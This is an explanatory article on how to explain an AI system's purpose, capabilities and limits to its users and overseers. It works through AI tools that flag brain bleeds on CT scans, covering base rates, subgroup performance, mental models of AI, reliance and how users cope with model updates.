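# Explaining an AI system's purpose, capabilities and limits to its users and overseers

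## What does it mean to explain an AI system to its user in context?

People who work with an AI system see its outputs, such as a score, a warning or a paragraph of text. The value of an output depends on facts it does not contain, such as what the system's makers designed it to do, how often it is right, and in what kinds of cases it goes wrong. A contextual explanation supplies those facts by describing the system's purpose, capabilities and limits in a way that suits the task, the setting, the reader and the moment of use. The European Union's AI Act requires part of this explanation for some systems.

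A hypothetical hospital uses software to analyse each head CT scan. If the software finds signs of bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage), it flags the patient on the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the scan and writes the report. From time to time, a senior colleague reviews flags and reports to check how well the software and the radiologists are performing. The facts about the software come from real products sold by several companies.

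The radiologist has to know what a flag means before she can use it. The purpose of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, for example, is to help clinicians decide which scans to read first, according to the summary the US Food and Drug Administration published when it cleared the product for sale (FDA, 2025). The product doesn't remove any scans from the queue, and Brainomix does not intend it for diagnosis. A flag therefore means "read this scan sooner", which is a much weaker claim than "this patient is bleeding".

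She also needs to know how often the software is right. In Brainomix's test on 341 scans, 167 of them with a bleed, it flagged 96.4% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and left 96.6% of the other scans unflagged (its specificity). She should also know which patients the figures don't cover. Brainomix excludes anyone who had neurosurgery in the past six weeks or a stroke diagnosis in the past four, along with scans that show tumours, abscesses, coils, shunts or movement.

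The senior colleague needs all of this and some things the radiologist does not. *A Real-World Demonstration of Machine Learning Generalizability* (2021), which tested a bleed detector, traced false alarms on post-operative scans to the training data, in which experts had labelled collections left by surgery as haemorrhage. An auditor who knows this will see a single cause instead of logging a string of separate errors, and will know that telling radiologists to be more careful won't remove that cause.

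### Purpose, capabilities and limits

An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider (the company behind the tool) designed it for, including the conditions of that use. Its capabilities are what it does within that purpose and how well, as measured on a stated set of cases. Its limitations are the known or foreseeable conditions under which it performs worse than stated, or for which nobody tested it.

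Purpose, capabilities and limits overlap more than their definitions suggest. The stated purpose of Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, another tool in the FDA's files, covers acute subdural haematoma, a fresh bleed under the brain's outer membrane, but not old bleeds. A different product, Aidoc, had a similar gap that was measured as a weakness when it caught two of eight chronic (old) subdural bleeds at the Geneva University Hospitals. A third maker states that its software reliably identifies haemorrhages of 0.4 millilitres or more, which describes both a capability and a limit. Radiologists need to be able to find these facts, but it matters little which heading they appear under.

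The user aims to interpret the system's outputs correctly, by taking each output to mean what it is evidence for and being as certain of it as the system's performance in such cases warrants.

### What context adds to a manual

Most of these facts could appear in a general manual, and many do. But a manual describes the product, and the radiologist has to interpret one flag for one patient in her own hospital.

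The explanation a user needs depends first on the task. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), researchers have used bleed detectors both before the radiologist reads the scans, to sort the queue, and afterward, as a second reader. When the software is a second reader, the radiologist has to judge the cases where it disagrees with her. In one study of 5,965 scans, the software found two bleeds that radiologists had missed. In 59 other scans, it wrongly failed to flag a bleed that the radiologist had reported. A radiologist facing a disagreement needs those counts, and a sensitivity figure from a triage manual is a poor substitute.

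A system's performance figures depend on the setting. When Brainomix broke its results down by make of scanner, only seven of the bleeds were on scans from Siemens machines. The software caught six of them, with a confidence interval of 49% to 99%. A hospital that owns only Siemens scanners therefore learns rather little from the headline figure of 96%.

The mix of patients matters as well. About half the scans in Brainomix's test showed a bleed, and at that proportion some 96 flags in 100 are right. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran Aidoc on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva, of which 15.4% showed a bleed. Put Brainomix's two rates together with Geneva's mix and about 84 flags in 100 would be right, with no change in the software at all. (Aidoc's own measured figure there was 73.)

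Which information is useful depends on the reader. Brainomix's software sends phone notifications with compressed preview images that are unfit for diagnosis. The warning about these images may be the most important sentence in the documentation for an emergency doctor who looks at the phone in a corridor, but it hardly matters to a radiologist at a diagnostic workstation.

Context also includes when the system is used, because a manual describes the system only as it was at the time of writing. The study *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) followed a bleed detector through three versions. The detector's performance improved significantly between the first and the third as developers incorporated radiologists' feedback. Accuracy figures from version 1 would have misled users of version 3, in this case by making them too sceptical.

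Some information is useful only while the user is interpreting a particular result. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), researchers ran a set of monitoring models beside a commercial detector and used their agreement to mark the scans where its output deserved less confidence and a longer review. For scans that the detector had called positive, the gain in accuracy outweighed the false alarms at every prevalence of bleeding they examined. For scans it had called negative, the gain outweighed the false alarms only when 30% of scans contained a bleed, so even a well-timed warning has to suit the setting where it is used.

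### Two things people confuse with it

An output explanation describes why the system produced one particular output. For medical images, it is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the region behind the result. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, write that explainable AI, the research field that produces such overlays, tries to describe why a system gave a certain output, whereas a behaviour description covers the patterns its outputs follow. A behaviour description is a short statement of how the system performs on a recognisable kind of case, for instance "this tool often marks calcium deposits as blood". People can use it as one part of a contextual explanation.

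The Geneva scans show how someone could have an explanation of the output and still misread the flag. On one scan, the heatmap coloured a spot in the right basal ganglia, deep in the brain, as haemorrhage. The spot was a calcification, which looked harmless to an expert but was bright on CT, like fresh blood. The heatmap correctly showed which region the software had labelled, but a reader would also need to know what commonly causes false flags. Of 101 false flags, 35 came from thickened membranes, 16 from dense masses, 16 from image artefacts, 10 from calcifications and 10 from blood vessels. The Geneva radiologists did not see the software's results while they worked, so the study did not measure how many of them the heatmap would have misled.

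The look-alikes that cause false flags also vary from study to study. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of scans after injury, calcification was the most common, accounting for 16 of 46 false flags. A hospital would benefit from keeping its own tally of what causes them.

Aidoc missed 53 bleeds in Geneva, about half of them subdural. It drew heatmaps only on scans it classified as positive, so an unflagged scan has no overlay for the radiologist to inspect. Radiologists therefore have to learn about the tool's misses from a source other than its output.

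People also mistake a notice that they are dealing with AI for a contextual explanation. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* lists awareness that one is interacting with AI separately from a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations", and from information on the factors behind an output. It also calls for the information to be "appropriate to the context".

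Users who are told only that an AI was involved can still misread its output. Suppose the radiologist's screen shows that an AI has processed a brain CT and raised no flag. She might take that as mild reassurance that there is no bleed. But if the tool is the version of Annalise Enterprise that FDA (2026) cleared, it detects acute infarct, brain tissue that has died for lack of blood, so the missing flag is not evidence about bleeding.

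### The people involved

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, this is the software company. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, this is the hospital. The user is the radiologist, because she works with the outputs. An overseer is someone assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The affected person is the patient, about whom doctors make decisions with the system's help.

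A good contextual explanation needs information from both the provider and the deployer. The provider knows how its experts labelled the training scans and what the tests found. The hospital deploying the system knows which scanners it owns, how many of its patients come from neurosurgery, and whether a flag arrives before or after the radiologist has read the scan.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" in its use for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they must. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it,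 so a doctor who happens to be nearby does not count as an overseer.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system, the work or staff training. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In a worked example on head CT, they list what the people in each layer monitor. What those people need to know about the tool depends on what they monitor.

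| Layer | Who, in the CT example | What they watch | What they need to know about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | Each flag or score, beside the image and the patient's history | Which findings it covers, what it tends to miss, which look-alikes set it off |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, shifts after an update | Expected rates by scanner and patient group, version history, how experts labelled the training data |
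| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, incident reports, signs of use outside the approved purpose | The approved purpose and exclusions, the certified performance |

One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist is a user when she reads a flag and a real-time overseer when she overrides it. If she then reports a run of similar errors, she gives the systemic layer information it can use. Gaube and colleagues applied the scheme on paper in four fields, which shows that people can describe real work with it but not that it catches more errors. They also set conditions beyond knowledge, such as the authority to act.

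The senior colleague belongs to the systemic layer, and she also needs to understand her own method of checking. In *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022), experts reviewed only the scans on which software had found a bleed and the radiology report apparently had not. Of 1,936 scans, 29 fit that description. In six of these, the report did mention a bleed, but the program that searched the reports had overlooked it. Among the other 23, the experts found six real bleeds that the radiologists had missed. This method requires little reading, but it cannot find a bleed that both the radiologist and the software overlooked. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, instead drew a random sample of urgent scans from 44 British hospitals, which requires more reading but can find such bleeds.

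### What the user brings to the output

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about how a system behaves and when it fails. Cabrera and colleagues point out that people use these beliefs to decide whether to accept or override an output, so gaps in them can lead people to accept a wrong output or override a correct one.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is more likely to be right than the user is, and not otherwise. For example, a radiologist might look again when the tool flags a faint line of blood she had missed, then dismiss the next flag because it marks a calcified artery.

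Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the CT example, the radiologist might look at an unflagged scan more quickly than they would without the tool.

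## Why does an overseer need this explanation to read an output correctly?

The case for giving overseers a contextual explanation rests on four premises:

1. An output is evidence only relative to what the system was built to detect, on whom, and how reliably.
2. People who don't know these things form wrong mental models of the system.
3. Telling them corrects those models.
4. People with corrected models make better decisions.

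The argument needs all four. Someone could accept that a flag means little without its error rates and still doubt that a page of error rates would change what a radiologist does. The claim about evidence is mostly arithmetic, and there are several experiments on the mental models people form when left to themselves. Whether telling people corrects their beliefs, and whether corrected beliefs lead to better decisions, are also empirical questions. The trials that test them come later, in "Do people judge AI outputs better once they know the system's limits?". (A better decision also takes time and the authority to act, which no explanation supplies.)

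### What a flag is worth

A hypothetical tool flags head CT scans for bleeding. It has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of scans with bleeding, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of scans without bleeding unflagged.

The radiologist has a flagged scan and wants to know the chance that it shows a bleed. Neither number gives that chance. Sensitivity is the chance that a scan with a bleed gets flagged. To work out the chance she wants, she also needs the base rate, which is the share of all scans that show bleeding. Here is the calculation for 1,000 scans at two hospitals.

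| | Hospital A: 10% of scans show a bleed | Hospital B: 2% of scans show a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags (95% of those) | 95 | 19 |
| Scans without a bleed | 900 | 980 |
| False flags (10% of those) | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 185 | 117 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95 / 185 = 51% | 19 / 117 = 16% |

At hospital A a flag is right about half the time, and at hospital B about five flags in six are false alarms. In general:

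share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A scan with a bleed is 9.5 times as likely to be flagged as a scan without a bleed (95% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a bleed by 9.5 at any hospital where those two rates hold. The odds go from 1:9 to 9.5:9 at hospital A, and from 1:49 to 9.5:49 at hospital B. The flag is equally strong evidence at both hospitals, but the radiologists start from different odds, so they should end up with different beliefs.

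It would help if the tool did this calculation itself and printed a probability beside each flag, but that probability would depend on an assumed base rate. Software set up for hospital A would print 51% at hospital B, where the correct figure is 16%.

Real products perform much like the invented one. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* tested a scanner's built-in detector on 432 emergency scans, 52 of which showed a bleed. Its sensitivity was 98.1% and its specificity 89.7%. Of its 90 flags, 39 were false, so only 56.7% were correct. A radiologist who had read only the sensitivity figure could easily have taken each flag for a near certainty. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the share of correct flags among unselected emergency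 patients at 49.6% to 60.8%.

The base rate can also vary within one hospital. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 38.4% of patients with major trauma had a bleed, compared with 9.6% of those with minor trauma. With the invented tool, about 86% of flags would be right in the first group and about 50% in the second. A radiologist should therefore give a flag more weight when the patient has major trauma.

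A radiologist needs to know which types of bleed a tool tends to miss, as well as how often it misses bleeds overall. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* covers 4,203 scans that a hospital ran through a product called Viz.ai ICH. Its overall sensitivity was 85%, but it caught 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue and only 44% of bleeds in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers. A radiologist who is worried about blood in the ventricles should therefore not be very reassured by an unflagged scan. Yet the product's flags were right 81% of the time, because its specificity was 98%. It missed a larger share of bleeds than the scanner-integrated detector did, but its flags were more likely to be correct, and a radiologist could not tell this from a flag on a worklist.

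### When to follow the system

Once the radiologist knows how reliable the tool is, she needs a rule for when to follow it. Under appropriate reliance, she follows it only for the kinds of case where it is more often right than she is.

In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, 20 are blurred because the patient moved. The tool is right on 78 of the 80 clear scans and 12 of the 20 blurred ones. The radiologist, working alone, would be right on 76 of the clear scans and 15 of the blurred ones.

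| What she does | Clear scans right (of 80) | Blurred scans right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Never follows it | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Follows it on clear scans only | 78 | 15 | 93 |

If she knew only the two averages, 90 and 91, she would conclude that the tool couldn't help her. To find the better policy, she needs the tool's results for blurred and clear scans separately. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes the same point about generative AI: a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies and users can't tell where it is low. Evaluators can produce such breakdowns. For example, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, grouped 527 consecutive scans by whether they contained artefacts.

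The rule only works with categories she can recognise before she decides, such as blur, which she can see at a glance. She can't sort scans by type of bleed in advance, because she would have to find the blood first. So the 44% figure for ventricular bleeds is a reason to search the ventricles carefully on every scan, but she can't use it to decide which scans to take over from the tool.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) give a more general version of the rule in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. A person should use the system's answer if her own would lead to a greater loss. Nobody knows in advance which answer is better in a given case, so the researchers group past cases into regions where the same choice was usually best and describe each region in plain language.

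Weighing errors by the harm they do can reverse the advice about when to follow the tool. Suppose the radiologist's five errors on the blurred scans are all missed bleeds, while the tool's eight are all false alarms. If a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, her errors do 50 units of harm and the tool's do 8, so she should follow the tool on blurred scans. The explanation should therefore report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of case, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

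The overseer also needs to know how reliable her own judgment is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work in which reliance depends on how often people think the model is right, how often they think they are right, and what they stand to gain or lose. An explanation of the AI system addresses only the first of these.

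### What people assume when nobody tells them

The experiments suggest that without this explanation, people often don't arrive at roughly the right beliefs, and that some of their mistakes follow a pattern.

One mistake is to expect an AI system to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a human or AI partner. The researchers had picked AI systems that scored about as well as the human partners on each topic, but participants who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and human partners only 0.8 points above. Participants who got feedback noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they still expected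 its scores on different topics to rise and fall together far more than a person's. Someone with that belief would assume that because Viz.ai ICH is so good at finding blood in brain tissue, it must also be good at finding it in the ventricles.

Another mistake is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 maths problems to an early version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its failures were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Yet the 911 participants who had to predict its success expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as another group's predictions about a human test-taker. They also lowered their rating of the AI more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed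 a hard one.

In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Some were mistakes a person might make, and others were bizarre. 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot after seeing the bizarre answers, compared with 49% after the humanlike ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the people who turned away were underrating it, and wrong mental models can therefore lead people to rely on a system too little as well as too much.

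People make a similar mistake when they predict an AI's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to human choices than to the model's.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate. When they did revise it, the changes were predictable enough that a small language model could learn to forecast them. Some revisions were mistaken.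 For example, participants who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity thought it more likely that the model could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then used the forecasts to simulate people deciding which questions to hand to each of eight language models. When the simulated people needed only 50% confidence to hand over a question, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. When they needed 99% confidence, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the far weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. The gap is small, the people were simulated, and the models are now old. Still, the result suggests that greater capability alone doesn't solve the problem, since people who see a system succeed may trust it in places where it fails.

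*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) complicates the account of easy and hard tasks. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of the attempts to fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed each result in advance, earning $0.10 for a correct guess, and afterwards saw a summary that included the error rate. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. A participant whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth.

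Participants who had seen more errors bid less, with averages of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161). The researchers had expected easy-task errors to discourage people more. They did find a significant effect of that kind on a survey measure of how useful participants expected AI to be, and an exploratory analysis found lower bids after five easy-task errors among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

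So people may judge a machine by human standards of difficulty and still not act on that judgment. That counts against a simple reading of Dreyfuss and Raux, but it doesn't show that the participants understood the tool, because the bids measure reliance. Someone with an accurate mental model who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams would bid low for simple diagrams and high for complex ones, and we can't tell from the average bid whether anyone did.

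A person indifferent to risk who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time would bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents from the highest rate to the lowest. The actual bids dropped by only 6 cents over the same range. This is weak evidence of a wrong mental model, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their prompting more than the tool.

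### Can't a skilled overseer learn the limits by using the system?

Most of these participants were beginners working on toy tasks. A radiologist reads thousands of scans with the same tool, so it's reasonable to expect her to find its weaknesses on her own.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional for retranslation, and a program then used the resulting text to answer a question. They scored points when the program answered correctly, but lost some of those points for each sentence they had sent. Over the session, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at picking out the sentences that mattered. People with only basic French didn't, and tended to send more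 sentences to be safe. So practice teaches people a system's limits, provided they know enough about the task to recognise an error.

However, conditions in that study made learning easier, because 11 of the 16 translated passages contained an error serious enough to spoil the answer. Even so, participants were slow to notice that the system did worse on some topics than on others. They learned mostly from visible problems, such as incomplete sentences.

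Frequent feedback doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. Two-thirds of the participants in the study by Kelly and colleagues learned the true scores after every set of questions. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then barely changed. After all 16 sets, they still rated the high-scoring AI systems about 0.6 points above equally good human partners, and their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average. Feedback improved their estimates of their own scores even less. Participants whose partners scored about three points below them still predicted similar scores for both.

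Dreyfuss and Raux let people learn for longer. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans were better on one colour-coded set of problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was far better on the other (66% against 23%). At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets. In a second group, which saw the AI without its name and other humanlike touches, only 15% did. The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but the result suggests that how a provider presents a system affects how well people learn its limits. Participants saw results only for the option they picked, so anyone who stopped choosing the AI for one set stopped learning how well it did on that set.

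Professional expertise may not solve the problem. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

Learning from experience is harder in a hospital than in any of these experiments, partly because the most important failures are rare. The scanner-integrated detector missed one bleed in 432 scans. The invented tool, at a base rate of 2%, misses one in 1,000, so a radiologist would have to read about 10,000 scans to see ten misses, and even ten may be too few to reveal a pattern. The scanner-integrated detector also produced 39 false alarms in the same 432 scans. A radiologist who sees that many will soon know what triggers them, so she can learn when to doubt a flag long before she learns when to doubt the absence of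 one.

Feedback on misses also comes late, if at all. When the tool raises a false alarm, she can see the calcification that caused it in the image. If she and the tool both overlook a bleed, nothing on the screen shows the error. To establish the correct readings of those 432 scans, two radiologists reviewed them alongside the clinical records and final diagnoses. Without such a review, her record of the tool's misses includes only the ones she caught.

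Learning from outcomes also means that the outcome has to happen first. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who were new to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) formed their mental models by reacting to what the agents had done, with few clear cues beforehand. The tasks were deliberately simple, so little was at stake. If a radiologist learns the same way, a patient may be harmed in the process.

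Finally, what an overseer has learned about a system may stop being true when the provider updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse even though the new version is more accurate overall.

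Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which players judged whether objects were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer, and players could accept it or pay to work out the true answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned $0.04 and accepting a wrong one lost $0.16. The assistant was initially right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To do better, players had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Players' results improved when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the assistant's errors again.

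Such updates may be common. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, giving the second model in each pair far more data than the first. The second model was better in every pair, yet the share of the first model's correct cases that it also got right ranged from 40% to 76%. A developer can calculate that share before releasing an update and tell users which kinds of case have changed, so that they don't have to discover the new errors one at a time.

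## What should the explanation contain, and when should each part be given?

A software company could give a radiologist hundreds of facts about a bleed detector, but most of them would not change how she interprets its flags. Studies in which people worked with an AI system and asked for information about it are a useful starting point for finding the facts that would. They are only a starting point because people don't always ask for what would improve their decisions.

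### What users asked for

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind single predictions, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset about the system's strengths and limitations, its medical point of view, and its design objective, meaning what its developers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they seek a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely can allow for that when the two disagree.

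*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same team then tried to supply this information for a working system that grades prostate cancer. The team wrote onboarding slides, which 20 pathologists read before an eight-week study of the system. Some of the information pathologists had asked for did not exist yet. For instance, they wanted to know how well the system performed on crushed tissue, but nobody had recorded which biopsies contained any.

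*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people who had marked student work oversaw an AI grader. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most started by regrading every answer themselves and found this inefficient. Afterwards, all four workshop groups wanted to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its grades. Their suggestions included accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations of individual grades.

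One group also linked their difficulty as overseers to this lack of knowledge. "You don't have much information about the system," one member said, adding that the shift from grading to overseeing would otherwise have been easier. Nobody tested that hypothesis, and it comes from a very small group, but it makes sense, because someone who doesn't know where a grader goes wrong has no good basis for choosing which answers to check. The participants had to guess that the AI would do worst on extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points.

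Users also care about the case in front of them. For *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2021), Gu, Huang and colleagues watched eight pathologists use a tool for finding tumours and concluded that it should show the evidence behind each recommendation. A contextual explanation therefore has to work alongside explanations of individual outputs.

### The contents, item by item

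The ten items below draw on these requests and on what providers already publish. (The EU AI Act has its own list, which "What does the law require providers and deployers to explain, and to whom?" sets out.)

The explanation should begin with the system's purpose and the uses its provider excludes. Otherwise, a radiologist can mistake a sorting aid for a diagnostic tool. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, recommend naming the uses that people might easily confuse with the intended one. A bleed detector, for example, might need a warning that it doesn't look for blocked blood vessels. The explanation should also state the design objective. In the prostate project, pathologists minded missed tumours far more than false alarms, which they could catch themselves, so the team retuned the model to miss fewer tumours. A user who knows this will expect some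 extra false alarms and won't mistake them for a malfunction.

Users also need to know the system's inputs, so that they don't count a piece of evidence twice or leave it out. Suppose a patient has fallen downstairs. If the software used the referral note, its flag already reflects the fall, and a radiologist who raises her suspicion again because of the fall will be too confident. If it used only the images, she has to take the fall into account herself. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another project to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata", which is too vague to help a doctor with this. They got a more useful answer by asking, "What inputs does it not take in that a doctor would normally consider?" They also asked which inputs the model used that the doctor couldn't see on the screen.

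The explanation should next cover what the output means and what it does not mean. *DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) presents a web page that runs four models for predicting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The page displays "High Risk of DR!" if the result from the doctor's chosen model is above 0.5, and "Low Risk of DR!" otherwise. But two of the models return a numerical score and the other two return only a yes or no, so "High Risk" doesn't stand for the same probability across the four, or for any known probability. Xu and colleagues also haven't verified whether the models predict future disease or detect existing disease. They warn that their evidence gives no basis for ruling out the disease after a low result, but a doctor who saw only the words "Low Risk" could easily rule it out.

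Performance figures need a metric, a test population and a threshold. The last section showed what happens when a reader has sensitivity but no base rate. The threshold matters for a similar reason. A typical detector computes a score for each scan and flags the scans whose score is above a set level. Suppose that at one level the invented tool from the last section has its usual sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 90%, and that at a higher level the two figures are 85% and 98%. Among 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a bleed, the results are:

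| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 95 | 85 |
| False flags | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 5 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 83% |

The model is the same, but the change in threshold makes a flag much stronger evidence and a missing flag weaker evidence. A radiologist who learned the figures for one threshold and works at the other will misread both flags and missing flags.

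She should also know whose judgement counted as correct in the test. For the prostate system, the standard was the judgement of urological subspecialists, and many of the pathologists thought this important. One wrote that without such background they might have been more inclined to ignore the model and go with their own first impression.

The explanation should give results by subgroup so that users don't apply the average to everyone. Mitchell and colleagues want providers to report combinations of groups as well as single ones, and cite a failed lawsuit against General Motors to show why. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women, but the women it hired as secretaries were white. Similarly, suppose a bleed detector catches 45 of 50 bleeds in patients over 80, and 45 of 50 on an old scanner. Both results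 are 90%, yet it might catch only four of the eight bleeds in patients over 80 on the old scanner. Eight bleeds are too few to establish the rate, and finer groups will more often have too few cases, so each result should come with the number of cases behind it.

Providers can only report on subgroups they have labelled. Cai and colleagues at first did not label difficult kinds of tissue because experts' time was expensive. They paid for these labels later, mainly to find the model's errors after it had stopped improving. The labels also let them describe its weaknesses to users.

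Knowing how a system tends to fail helps users interpret its output. A radiologist who knows that the tool also flags calcifications won't assume that every bright spot it marks is blood. She is also less likely to give up on the tool after a strange error. In the parenting-chatbot experiment, bizarre errors put people off more than humanlike ones. The prostate model sometimes drew a line through a single gland and labelled one half cancerous, which no pathologist would do. The onboarding slides explained that the model had learned to match visual patterns, without any knowledge of biology, and Cai and colleagues found that one or two examples of bewildering errors helped to explain this. Collecting the examples took some work because each engineer knew about different ones and nobody had kept a list.

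Some conditions, such as movement during a scan or an unusual scanner setting, make the system perform worse overall. A user who doesn't know about them will trust an output from a poor image as much as one from a good image. The explanation should mention these conditions separately because the software can often detect them and warn the user.

The explanation should also list what nobody has tested. If it lists only the groups on which a tool does badly, a radiologist may assume that the tool works on children when nobody has tested it on them. She also needs to respond differently to a poor result than to a missing one, because she can allow for an error rate only if she knows it.

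After an update, users need to know which kinds of cases the system now handles better or worse. Otherwise, they have to relearn where it fails by trial and error, as players did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

The last item is advice on what to do when in doubt. Cai and colleagues first gave pathologists standard performance measures, but the pathologists didn't know how to apply these in their work, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case. The team then compared the model with general pathologists and found that it was especially good at separating the mildest grade of cancer from the next one up. Pathologists tended to diagnose the higher grade too often. The onboarding slides therefore advised that if a pathologist was hesitating between these two grades and the system had chosen the milder one, this might be a case for considering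 its suggestion carefully. Because this advice starts from the pathologist's own doubt, she can tell when it applies. In feedback after the study, pathologists rated it the most useful part of the onboarding.

### Who the existing documents are for

Several kinds of document already cover some of these items. Most of their authors had readers other than the overseer in mind.

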